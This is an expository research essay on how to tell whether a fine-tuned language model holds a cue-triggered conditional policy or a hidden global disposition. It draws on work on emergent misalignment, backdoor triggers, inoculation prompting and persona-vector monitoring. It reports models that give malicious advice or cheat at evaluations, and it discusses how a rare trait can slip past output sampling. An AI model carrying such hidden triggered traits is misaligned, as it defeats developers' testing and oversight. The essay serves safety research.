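# Representing a Conditional Policy Versus Holding a Global Disposition in Fine-Tuned Language Models

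## Traits trained with a cue and what is asked about them

Fine-tuning further trains a working language model on a smaller set of examples that show how it should behave. A few thousand examples are usually enough to teach the model a certain answer format or improve how it handles a certain kind of request. However, the examples often contain patterns the developer didn't intend to teach, and the model can learn those too. A trait is a behavioral tendency that fine-tuning instils or suppresses, such as giving harmful advice.

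A model can learn to show a trait only on some inputs. For example, if every example of harmful advice in the training data follows the same opening instruction, the model may give harmful advice when that instruction is present and ordinary advice otherwise. The instruction is a cue, a feature of the input that accompanied the trait in training. (Researchers who study backdoors, where an attacker plants such an association, usually call it a "trigger".) Inputs are cued if they contain the cue and uncued otherwise. A model has a conditional policy if it has learned a rule to show the trait when the cue is present and behave normally otherwise. It has a global disposition if it tends to show the trait across inputs in general, cued or uncued.

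Behavior alone is often enough to distinguish a conditional policy from a global disposition. If a model gives harmful advice on uncued questions, the trait has spread beyond its cue, which is called behavioral leakage. Models are harder to classify when their uncued answers look normal but measurements of their internal states do not.

### The parts of a model that matter here

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by picking one token at a time. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make example answers more probable.

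Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer, known together as an adapter. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Because the original weights don't change, a researcher can run the same question with and without the adapter and compare what happens inside the model.

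A system prompt is text, usually hidden from the user, that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role or rules. It is the most common cue in this field because it is easy to add to every training example and leave out later.

While a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Most of the measurements here concern the residual stream, a running total that passes through the whole network. Each layer reads the current total and adds its own output to it, so what an early layer writes stays available to later ones. *Talking Heads* traced this process in detail in two language models, where some layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them.

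A trace is any measurable internal difference between a fine-tuned model and a comparison model, whatever that difference means. Researchers can look for a trace by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether the cue is present, from the activations. They can also measure movement along a trait direction.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence concerns one trait, emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues coined the term after finding that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found it under a wider range of conditions, including reinforcement learning and models that had never had safety training.

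Even in small models, fine-tuning on harmful advice in one domain can produce many misaligned answers in others. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless recommendations about extreme sports. They then asked each copy 168 questions from other domains, repeating each question eight times. The medical copy gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial copy 34.5% and the sports copy 27.3%.

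### Trait directions and projections

A trait direction is a direction in a model's activations along which trait-showing and trait-free states differ. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) popularised the idea under the name persona vector, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make up facts. The computation is short. Take N questions, each with one answer that shows the trait and one that does not. Run the model over both answers, record the residual stream at a chosen layer, and average over the tokens of each answer. Call the results h⁺ for the trait-showing answer and h⁻ for the trait-free one. The direction is the average difference, which one then scales to length 1:

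v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)  and  v̂ = v / ‖v‖

Haseeb and Tahir computed it this way from 50 pairs of answers. An answer meant to show the trait may not do so, so the pairs need some care. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studied altruism in economic games, had another language model rate every answer from 0 to 100 and kept only the pairs in which the answer meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

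To ask whether fine-tuning has moved a model along the direction, take the base model's average activation m on some set of inputs and the fine-tuned model's average activation m′ on the same inputs. The projection of the shift is

s = (m′ − m) · v̂

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products.

This example uses activations with two entries, though real ones have thousands. Suppose that on one question the trait-showing answer gives the activation (5, 5) and the trait-free answer gives (1, 1), and that on another question they give (7, 3) and (5, −1). The differences are (4, 4) and (2, 4), and their average is v = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose that on ordinary questions the base model's average activation is (3, 1) and the fine-tuned model's is (5, 2). The shift is (2, 1), and its projection onto v̂ is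 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Trait-showing and trait-free answers are on average 5 apart along this direction, so fine-tuning has moved the average activation by 40% of that distance. The rest of the shift has length 1 and is at right angles to v̂, so it doesn't affect the measurement.

That number can include changes caused by fine-tuning alone. To subtract them, a researcher fine-tunes a matched comparison model in the same way but without the trait, for instance on correct medical advice instead of harmful advice. If the comparison model's shift is (1, 1), its projection is 1.4, so only 0.6 of the original 2.0 can be attributed to the trait.

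The figures also depend on the measure. Haseeb and Tahir report the change in cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the activation and the direction but not on their lengths. In the example, the shift that covered 40% of the distance raises the cosine by 0.03, from 0.82 to 0.85. In Haseeb and Tahir's three models, all openly misaligned, the cosine changed by 0.07 to 0.09 at the layer they chose. These changes are hard to interpret without a scale from the same model and layer.

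A more serious concern is that the direction v may capture more than harm. If the harmful answers in the pairs are also shorter or more confident than the harmless ones, v will also encode brevity and confidence. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their own direction may encode differences in content or style, and they do not treat it as a direct measure of misalignment.

Where in the text the activations are read also matters. Averages over a model's answer partly reflect the words of that answer. The last token of the prompt comes before the model has written anything, and Anthropic found that persona vectors are already active there when the answer that follows will show the trait. For a model whose answers look clean, the last prompt token is the more interesting place to look.

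### Inoculation prompting

A safety measure called inoculation prompting has made these questions pressing. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Inoculation Prompting* for training data that teach something useful and something unwanted together, and Wichers and colleagues developed it at the same time. The developer adds a prompt requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then fine-tunes as usual. When the model is later used without that prompt, the trait mostly does not appear. According to Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic has used the method on Claude Opus 4.6, where the training carried a high risk of teaching bad behavior, and on Claude Mythos Preview, as a second line of defense against misaligned generalization.

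The clearest demonstration is a toy experiment with harmless traits. Tan and colleagues had a language model rewrite worked solutions to short mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and kept only the rewrites whose content was still correct. After fine-tuning on these solutions, GPT-4.1 showed both habits even on general chat questions unrelated to mathematics.

They then repeated the training on the same capitalized Spanish answers, but began each example with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the prompt, this model replied in English, still often in capitals, although the fine-tuning data contained no English answers in capitals. A model trained with the prompt "You always capitalize your responses." instead replied in Spanish, almost never in capitals. However, training GPT-4.1 with the Spanish prompt also somewhat weakened its tendency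 to capitalize, for reasons that remained unclear.

A smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave similar results. With a neutral system prompt that asked for concise answers, the copy inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, and the copy inoculated against capitals answered in uncapitalised Spanish 96% of the time. When the neutral prompt did not mention concision, the 75% figure dropped to 35%, so prompts that look equally neutral can give quite different measurements.

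Sampled answers are a coarse measure, so Tan and colleagues also tracked the model's probabilities during training. They wrote ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O, and used the system prompt "Respond with a single word." For each question, they measured the log-probability of an answer in capitals but not Spanish ("WATER") and of one in Spanish but not capitals ("Agua"). A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and −5 means a chance of less than 1%. In the run inoculated against Spanish, the log-probability of the capitalised English answers rose quickly to nearly 0, while that of the uncapitalised Spanish answers soon levelled off. In the run inoculated against capitals, the reverse happened.

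The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of cheating at evaluation metrics, and on unpopular aesthetic tastes, each of which makes the model broadly misaligned. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. Without the prompt, the models still wrote insecure code, cheated, or expressed unpopular tastes, and they still gave a few misaligned answers.

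### Why the trait disappears with the prompt

One explanation is that the model never acquired the trait as a default. Training changes a model in proportion to how badly it predicts the examples, and the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose the base model gives a Spanish opening to an English question a probability of 0.001. The penalty is about 6.9, so training strongly increases that probability. If the prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish.", the probability might already be 0.95 and the penalty about 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about Spanish, but the capitals are as improbable as before, so training keeps making them more likely. Tan and colleagues suggest roughly this mechanism, in which the prompt removes the pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

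Their best evidence that inoculation works by making a trait unsurprising comes from an association they trained into the model themselves. They first trained Qwen to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers only. When this second stage used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", the model began answering in German under the Bob prompt too. When it used "You are Alice.", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt did not stop German from spreading. The prompt therefore helped only when the model already associated Alice with German.

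The other explanation is that the model acquired the trait but training tied it to the prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. They define a trait as conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the pattern elicits the trait much more strongly than a diverse set of prompts without the pattern. If so, the prompt's content need not matter, since any fixed text that accompanies every training example could become the cue. In several of the seven setups they examined, prompts unrelated to the trait, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, partly suppressed it.

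The Spanish-and-capitals setup was an exception, because the irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait. But when Riché and Warncke used a fixed inoculation prompt against one of the traits, both became weaker, which is hard to explain if the prompt only makes its own trait unsurprising. Rewording the prompt in thousands of ways, so that the model had no fixed text to associate with the traits, brought back the wanted trait and some of the unwanted one. These results come from one training run per condition on fairly weak models. Riché and Warncke conclude that both processes contribute, in proportions that vary strongly with the setup, and that when inoculation works well, its effect on the unwanted trait is mostly genuine.

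Tan and colleagues also allow for this possibility, suggesting that inoculated models may express the trait only when a contextual trigger is present. They measured log-probabilities under a neutral prompt, where both explanations predict that Spanish stays improbable, so the curves can't show which explanation is right.

Inoculation data also differ from ordinary backdoor data in showing only one half of a conditional policy. To build a backdoored model for another experiment, Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained a special string with 6,000 secure programs whose requests did not, so the data showed both halves. In the Spanish experiment, every example included the prompt, and nothing in the data showed how the model should answer without it. If an inoculated model has a conditional policy, the "otherwise behave normally" half came from its earlier training.

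### Clean answers and a shifted activation

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on harmful medical advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without the prompt, the model answers ordinary questions as harmlessly as the base model does. The developer then computes a trait direction for misalignment and reads the activations at the end of uncued questions. As in the earlier example, they have shifted by 2.0 along the direction, compared with 1.4 for a matched model trained on correct advice. Fine-tuning on medical text does not account for the difference of 0.6.

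One interpretation, the rule-knowledge reading, is that the trace on uncued inputs reflects a stored conditional policy and not an active trait. On this reading, the model has learned a rule that links a prompt to a kind of advice, and storing that rule, or checking whether it applies to each question, changes the activations even when the rule does not apply. A rule about harmful advice presumably involves the model's representation of harmful advice, so it would not be surprising if part of this change fell along the trait direction.

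The other interpretation is representational leakage, in which the trace on uncued inputs reflects the trait itself being partly active. The internal state that produces harmful advice when the prompt is present would also be present without it, but too weakly to change the answers the developer sampled.

The projection is 0.6 under either reading. Both readings can be partly true of the same model, and if the pairs used to compute the direction differed in style as well as harm, some of the 0.6 may reflect style rather than either reading.

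Africa and Holmes compared six ways of fine-tuning on reckless advice, measuring how far each had moved the model along the base model's recklessness direction when there was no system prompt. Models that had moved further also gave more dangerous advice that nobody had asked for. The rank correlation was positive for all three models on both sports and finance, ranging from 0.49 to 0.94. With six points per comparison, a correlation of 0.49 could easily be chance, though six positive results out of six are more persuasive. This pattern appears to support leakage, but it comes from comparing models that leak in their behavior to varying degrees, so it does not show what the shift means in a model that no longer leaks visibly.

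### What depends on the answer

The two readings imply different risks in deploying the model. If the trace is only a stored rule, the risk comes from the cue and inputs that resemble it. The developer can keep the cue out of the model's inputs and test similar inputs thoroughly. The range of inputs to test may be wider than it looks. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, points out that prompts can elicit the trait from an inoculated model without directly requesting it. If the trait is partly active on every input, keeping out the cue does not remove it, and a long conversation or another round of fine-tuning might then be enough to make it appear in the model's behaviour.

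More testing of the outputs is of limited help. The standard test for emergent misalignment, which Tan and colleagues used, samples 100 answers to each of eight questions. If none of the 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate of misaligned answers to those questions could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model would give close to 4,000 misaligned answers to a million such questions. The eight questions also cover very little of what users ask.

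A developer who makes the opposite mistake, treating every shift along a trait direction as an active trait, may discard a sound model or abandon a training method that was working. This is a practical concern because Anthropic proposes using persona vectors to monitor unwanted changes during training. Such a monitor would flag the 0.6 shift whichever reading is correct.

The developer in the example knows the cue, having written it, but an outside auditor may not. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) deals with an auditor who must certify a finished model without knowing the trigger or the behavior it sets off. For that auditor, even a trace that reflects only a stored rule is worth finding, because it may be the only sign that a cue exists.

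## What following a conditional rule requires a model to encode

The rule-knowledge reading rests on a short argument.

1. The model shows the trait when the cue is present and behaves normally when it is absent.
2. A model can do this only if it encodes the rule.
3. Whatever encodes the rule belongs to the model on every input, cued or uncued.
4. Measurements on uncued inputs should therefore find a trace, even if the trait has not leaked.

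If this is right, the developer who found a shift of 0.6 on uncued questions has little reason to worry, because a well-behaved conditional policy would also have produced a shift. The argument is more convincing as a prediction than as a proof, and it doesn't specify what kind of trace to expect.

### Testing the steps

Premise 1 comes from sampling, so it cannot rule out a trait that still appears rarely without the cue.

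Premise 2 is hard to deny when the cue is arbitrary. If the base model writes ordinary code after a random string and the fine-tuned model writes insecure code after it, fine-tuning must have changed the weights in a way that links the string to insecure code. But many inoculation prompts are not arbitrary. A base model usually answers in Spanish when the system prompt asks for Spanish, so it already follows the rule "Spanish if the prompt asks for it, otherwise English". Fine-tuning doesn't need to add anything for the model to keep following that rule, so the need to encode it predicts no trace. The argument is somewhat stronger when the base model only partly complies with the prompt, as a safety-trained model may when the prompt asks it to be evil.

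Premise 3 is true of weights but need not be true of activations. The smallest possible low-rank adapter shows why. It multiplies a layer's input x by one list of numbers, a, and uses the result to scale a second list, b, which it adds to the layer's output:

added vector = (a · x) b

Suppose an uncued input gives x = (3, 0) and the cue changes it to (3, 2). If a = (0, 1), the adapter adds 2b when the cue is present and nothing when it is absent, even though the weights contain a and b in both cases.

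Step 4 therefore does not strictly follow, but it is still a reasonable assumption. Fine-tuning penalizes only wrong outputs on the training examples. If every example contains the cue, as in inoculation prompting, no example discourages side effects on uncued inputs. If the data also include uncued examples, they discourage only the side effects that change the answers. Unless the network has some mechanism that prevents side effects on uncued inputs, their complete absence would be a coincidence.

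Even if developers could reliably predict that a trace would appear, finding it would not show that the trait still depends on its cue. Suppose a model that merely stores a rule leaves a trace 90% of the time, and a model with representational leakage always leaves one. A developer who initially thought the two equally likely should, after finding a trace, put the chance of leakage at 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%. The existence of a trace is almost no evidence either way, so useful evidence has to come from its size, direction or effects.

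### Five meanings of "encode"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "encode", which can refer to at least five things:

- the stored rule, meaning the change in the weights that makes cued answers differ from those of the base model;
- a representation of the cue, meaning activations that differ according to whether the cue is present;
- a representation of the trait's content, such as the idea of harmful medical advice, which is presumably active when a model summarizes a malpractice case;
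- an active tendency, meaning a state that makes trait answers more probable on the current input;
- a report of the rule, meaning the ability to describe it when someone asks.

To follow a rule about an arbitrary cue, a model must store the rule and have some sensitivity to the cue, because identical activations with and without the cue would produce identical answers. That sensitivity can be a matter of degree. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied two behaviors that inoculation had suppressed in Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. Prompts that brought a behavior back more strongly also produced a hidden state, before the model answered, that was closer to its state during training. This closeness predicted the behavior's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The finding is correlational, so the closeness may not cause the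 return, but it suggests that a cue's effect need not be all-or-nothing.

A model that follows a conditional rule needs the trait's content only on cued inputs, where it produces trait answers. The way it checks for the cue can be independent of the behavior that follows. Fine-tuning could still produce a model that represents the harmful answer on uncued questions and suppresses it, but the rule does not require this, because the base model already answered those questions normally. A model also does not need to be able to report a rule to follow it. The Gemma models described below followed theirs almost perfectly and could not report it.

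It is therefore reasonable to expect a trace of the stored rule or of the check for the cue. But the developer's 0.6 was along a trait direction. Explaining that requires a further assumption, such as that checking for the cue partly activates whatever the rule links to it.

### A toy model with four designs

The possibilities are easier to compare in numbers. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A log-odds of 0 means 50%, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose the base model's log-odds of giving a trait answer are −7, or 0.09%, and that moving the activation one unit along the trait direction adds 1:

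log-odds = −7 + t

where t is the distance moved.

In Design A, fine-tuning installs a gate that keeps t at 0 until the cue opens it, which raises t to 7 and brings the log-odds to 0. In Design B, fine-tuning adds 1 to t on every input, and the cue adds another 6. In Design C, fine-tuning adds 6 to t on every input, and the cue has no effect. In Design D, fine-tuning adds a constant shift of 1 at right angles to the trait direction. This shift has no effect by itself, but it allows the cue to raise t by 7.

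| Model | Uncued shift along the trait direction | Uncued shift at right angles | Uncued trait answers | Cued trait answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Design A | 0 | 0 | 0.09% | 50% |
| Design B | 1 | 0 | 0.25% | 50% |
| Design C | 6 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| Design D | 0 | 1 | 0.09% | 50% |

Design A is a counterexample to step 4, since it follows the rule and leaves no trace on uncued inputs. Engineers can build something very similar. *Programming refusal with conditional activation steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reads a model's activations while it processes a prompt and adds a steering vector only if they match a chosen category. Developers can use it to impose rules such as refusing whenever the input is about hate speech. When the method doesn't add the vector, the activations are the same as the unsteered model's. This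 shows that a mechanism can apply a rule conditionally without changing the activations on other inputs, but engineers designed this one, and fine-tuning may not produce one by itself.

A test of 800 answers would easily detect Design C, which would produce roughly 215 trait answers. Design B would be harder to detect because the same test would yield about two trait answers on average, and none about one time in seven. To distinguish Design B's rate of 0.25% from the base model's 0.09%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need about 11,000 answers from each model. Those samples would contain only about 27 trait answers from Design B and 10 from the base model.

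The internal difference is much easier to detect. The developer can run both models on the same questions and subtract one model's internal measurements from the other's, which cancels most of the variation between questions. If the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, the developer can measure the shift to within about 0.1 using a hundred questions. Design B would show a clear shift along the trait direction even while its outputs appeared free of the trait.

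The constant 1 makes trait answers more likely on every input, so that trace would reflect a real global disposition, not just the storage of the rule. Design B combines a strong conditional policy with a weak global disposition, which is a third possibility besides a pure conditional policy and a plainly visible global disposition. Over a million uncued answers, Design B would give about 1,600 more trait answers than the base model. If an unusual prompt added 4 to the log-odds of both models, the base model would show the trait 4.7% of the time and Design B 11.9%, and about 230 answers from each would be enough to tell them apart. This assumes that the effects of the prompt and the constant simply add up, which real networks do not guarantee.

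Design D leaves a trace as large as Design B's, but without the cue it is exactly as safe as the base model. A perfect trait direction would separate the two designs, with a projection of 1 for B and 0 for D, but measured directions are imperfect. If the developer's direction also picked up some of the other shift and pointed along (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), Design B would project to 0.8 and Design D to 0.6. Design D's harmless mechanism for detecting the cue would then score three-quarters as high as Design B's real tendency toward harm.

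### A constant vector that produced a conditional behavior

Design D has a close counterpart in a real model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, had to choose between a safe option and a risky one, such as a guaranteed 100 likes for a post or a gamble on 1,000 likes or none. The correct choice was the risky option if the system prompt contained a cue and the safe one otherwise. The experiment covered four such cues.

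In one version of the experiment, the researchers left the weights alone and trained a single vector, which they added inside one layer at the last token before the answer. The vector was the same whether or not the cue was present. The model still chose correctly almost 100% of the time on cued and uncued questions that it had not seen in training, although a constant vector might be expected to make it riskier everywhere or safer everywhere. A low-rank adapter did equally well.

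The proposed explanation involves attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each token has a key and a value, and the token receiving information has a query. The more closely the query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that token's value attention copies. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that some tokens in the cue happen to have values that point toward risk. The added vector would change the last token's queries to match those tokens' keys, so attention would copy their values and push the model toward risk. Without the cue, there would be no such tokens to match, so the vector would not have this effect.

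To test this, the researchers ran the model with the vector but replaced the last token's queries with the base model's, from a given layer through the final one. When the replacement covered every layer, the cue no longer produced risky choices, so the vector has to change where the last token attends for the cue to have this effect. The test does not show that the cue's values point toward risk, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

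Here every uncued input carried the full shift by construction, and the model still chose the safe option. This is the clearest evidence so far that a trace on uncued inputs can be part of how a model follows a conditional rule. However, accuracy only measures which option the model prefers, so a constant push toward risk as small as the one in Design B would hardly change it. The vector could therefore combine Designs B and D.

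The rule also differed from an ordinary conditional policy because it required the model to choose the safe option without the cue, rather than behave normally. In an earlier round, the group tried an ordinary conditional policy, training the model to take risks with the cue and keep the original model's choices without it. Accuracy on new questions was much worse, possibly because the original model's choices are harder to learn than a fixed preference for safety. Whatever the reason, the near-perfect result does not extend to ordinary conditional policies, which matter most here.

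The researchers required the vector to be constant, so the experiment cannot show whether ordinary fine-tuning would arrive at a constant shift. For traits without a cue, it often does. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained adapters on a single layer and recorded the vector each one added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage of naval history. Nearly all of these vectors lay along a single line. For example, an adapter that had learned to make cautious choices shifted the model's activations in the same way on both texts. The published comparison leaves out the task with a cue, where a gate would have been more useful.

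The vector that produces a behavior can also differ greatly from the one a researcher would compute. In another task, the model learned that a codename stood for a real city or a mathematical function. An obvious candidate for the learned vector is the difference between the real concept's activations and the codename's, and adding this difference worked well in early layers. But the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it and differed across random seeds. A change may therefore strongly affect behavior even if its projection onto a trait direction is small.

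### Rules that a prompt supplies

A rule written in a prompt is easier to analyze than one stored in weights, because the researcher can change any part of it. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three open models a rule to answer "dog" for numbers above 5 and "cat" otherwise, followed by eight worked examples and a new number. They tested whether the models checked the number and chose the word in separate internal steps.

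In activation patching, the researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and record whether the answer changes. Suppose the receiving run has the original rule and the number 7, so it would answer "dog". From each donor run, the researchers copy the residual stream at the last token in one layer. In two of the three donor runs, they swapped the rule's answers, so numbers above 5 called for "cat".

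| Donor run | Donor's own answer | Patched answer if the layer carries the truth of the condition | Patched answer if the layer carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 2 | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 2 | dog | cat | dog |

The swapped-rule donors help determine whether a patch carries the truth of the condition or the answer word, because the two possibilities predict opposite answers for these donors. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patches in layers 20 to 22 almost always transferred the truth of the condition. From layer 23 on, they transferred the answer word. Patching at the number had its largest effect around layers 14 and 15, which suggests that the model evaluates the condition there and later moves the result to the last token.

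This separation met a preset criterion in 17 of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages. Only Qwen3-8B in Tamil missed it, and narrowly. The pattern was the same for other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel, and when the answers were "block" and "allow" instead of the animals.

The models had a general signal for whether the condition was true, but the researchers found no general mechanism for the second step, choosing between the branches. They trained a small subspace of the activations to switch the answer between "dog" and "cat", which it did perfectly on new examples. It almost never worked for "fox" and "owl". In Gemma 3 4B, it still worked for "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so it depended on the answer words and not on the language of the rule.

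When a model follows a rule this way, its middle layers carry a distinct signal when the condition is false. A probe could detect that signal with no trait active, which is the kind of trace the rule-knowledge reading predicts. The experiment does not show that the content of the other branch is absent, because both answer words appear in the prompt and patching at the last token identifies only what drives the answer at that position.

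Fine-tuned rules differ from this setting in two ways. Here the prompt states the rule on every input, while a fine-tuned model has no rule text to read and may never form a separate signal for whether the cue is present. The dog-and-cat rule also names an answer for each case, whereas the uncued branch of a conditional policy is whatever the model would have done anyway, so an absent cue need not activate anything. Thavarasa and Sukumar tentatively compared the layers that carried the truth of the condition with a circuit, learned in pretraining, that identifies who receives an object in a sentence. None of the circuit's ten main attention heads fell in those layers, although heads of this kind tend to sit in late layers anyway.

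*A balloon effect* (2026), a study of hidden traits involving particular animals, also gives direct evidence that a trait's source can affect how a model represents it. Models given the trait in a system prompt represented it as a concept. A fine-tuned model represented it as a bias toward the first token of the animal's name, and banning that token kept the trait from reaching the output. This finding comes from one fine-tuning recipe, and others might store a trait more abstractly, but it is a good reason not to assume that a fine-tuned rule has the two-step structure of a rule in a prompt.

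### Whether "conditional" and "global" differ in kind

Design B has both a conditional policy and a global disposition, which raises the question of how different the two are. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about ordinary dispositions such as fragility.

A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if struck. Being struck is the stimulus condition (C), and breaking is the manifestation (M). The simple conditional analysis defines dispositions in these terms: an object is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed this analysis. On this view, a global disposition is also conditional. A model with a global disposition to give harmful advice gives it when asked for advice, but not when asked to sort a list.

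This suggests that "conditional" and "global" differ only in how wide the triggering conditions are. Some accounts of dispositions make this difference of degree explicit. Manley and Wasserman hold that an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases where C holds. Vetter drops the stimulus condition, so an object is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough proportion of the relevant cases.

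Whether a fine-tuned model is disposed to give harmful advice depends on which prompts count. A model that gives harmful advice only after one rare string has almost no disposition to do so across users' ordinary questions, but a very strong one across inputs that contain the string. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, argues that a disposition is not fully specified until someone states the circumstances. His example is a metallurgist who tests rods at 10 to 20 kelvin. A rod that breaks when she drops it in the laboratory would survive the same fall in her kitchen. Even there, it is still disposed to break in extreme cold, though not at household temperatures.

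The opposing answer starts from cases where the simple analysis fails. A fragile glass in thick packing would not break if struck, but most philosophers would still call it fragile. The packing is a mask, which blocks the manifestation of a disposition without removing the disposition itself. A fink removes the disposition just when the stimulus arrives. In Lewis (1997), *Finkish Dispositions*, a sorcerer is ready to make a fragile glass unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is physically identical to other fragile glasses from the same production line.

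Lewis therefore ties a disposition to a causal basis, an intrinsic property of the object that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response if the object kept that property for long enough. A packed glass and a steel bar both survive a blow, but only the glass has the structure that makes things shatter. By the same reasoning, two models could produce identical outputs, including equally clean uncued answers, even if only one had a causal basis for global harm. That model might have a constant push toward harm and a second mechanism that cancels it. The other might contain nothing that promotes harmful answers without the cue, as in Design A.

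A canceling mechanism inside the weights is part of the model, unlike the packing around a glass that masks its fragility. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that an object with a permanent, built-in mask or fink does not have the disposition. They compare two people who can drink milk without discomfort. Joon lacks lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, and adds some to his drink. He is lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme masks this. Jim's body produces lactase, and nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant with a built-in mask. On this view, a model that always cancels its push toward harm when the cue is absent has only the conditional disposition. If the developer instead placed a filter outside the model to block harmful answers, the filter would be an ordinary mask, and the model would still be disposed to give those answers.

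This verdict depends on where one draws the boundary of the object. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium that is disposed to melt down, although the larger system of uranium, boron rods and a fail-safe mechanism is not. Similarly, one part of a network might have a tendency toward harm that the whole network lacks. The verdict also depends on how permanent the mask is. Handfield and Bird accept that a temporary built-in mask may leave a disposition in place. A model's weights stay fixed while it answers questions, but further fine-tuning can change them, so a developer who plans to release the weights for others to train should hesitate to treat a learned cancellation as permanent.

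Other philosophers reject the rule against intrinsic masks. Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept intrinsic ones. Lewis allows an object to have two opposite dispositions at once, and suggests that a broad disposition with a mask and a narrower disposition without one may only be different ways of describing the same case. The usual objection, which Choi presses, is that allowing intrinsic masks would give objects absurdly many dispositions. Aluminum would be disposed to rust, with its protective oxide layer as the mask, and healthy birds would be disposed to fall out of the sky.

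Kittle replies that opposite dispositions are absurd only if both are strong and hold in the same circumstances. A young football player might count as disposed to run the ball all the way to the goal if he does so in 30% of attempts, and as disposed to drop it if he does so in 20%. Similarly, Design B has a strong disposition to answer uncued questions normally and a weak one to give harmful advice. The rate needed to count as a disposition depends on the purpose of the term, and can be lower when the event is rare and important. For harmful medical advice, Design B's rate of 0.25% is probably enough, at least when the base model's rate is less than half of that.

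## Internal measurements taken with the cue absent

Several groups have measured fine-tuned models on inputs that contain no cue, and most found a trace. Some identified the subject of the training data from the activations, others computed how far apart two models were, and only a few measured movement along a trait direction, as in the developer's figure of 0.6. The other measurements are useful because they show how many things other than an active trait can leave a trace.

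### Traces of the subject matter

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 fine-tuned models and their original models on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the passages. Averaging largely cancels what varies between passages and leaves the shift they have in common.

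Two techniques turned these average shifts into words. Patchscope inserts the shift at the end of a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating words, so that the model's next word tends to name what the shift represents. Steering adds an enlarged copy of the shift at every token while the model answers unrelated requests, such as writing a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned words like "stocks", "options" and "investments", and steering produced text about tripling the risk to raise returns. A second model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, and its shift produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

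A language-model agent that saw these results and could query the models five times identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with fifty queries.

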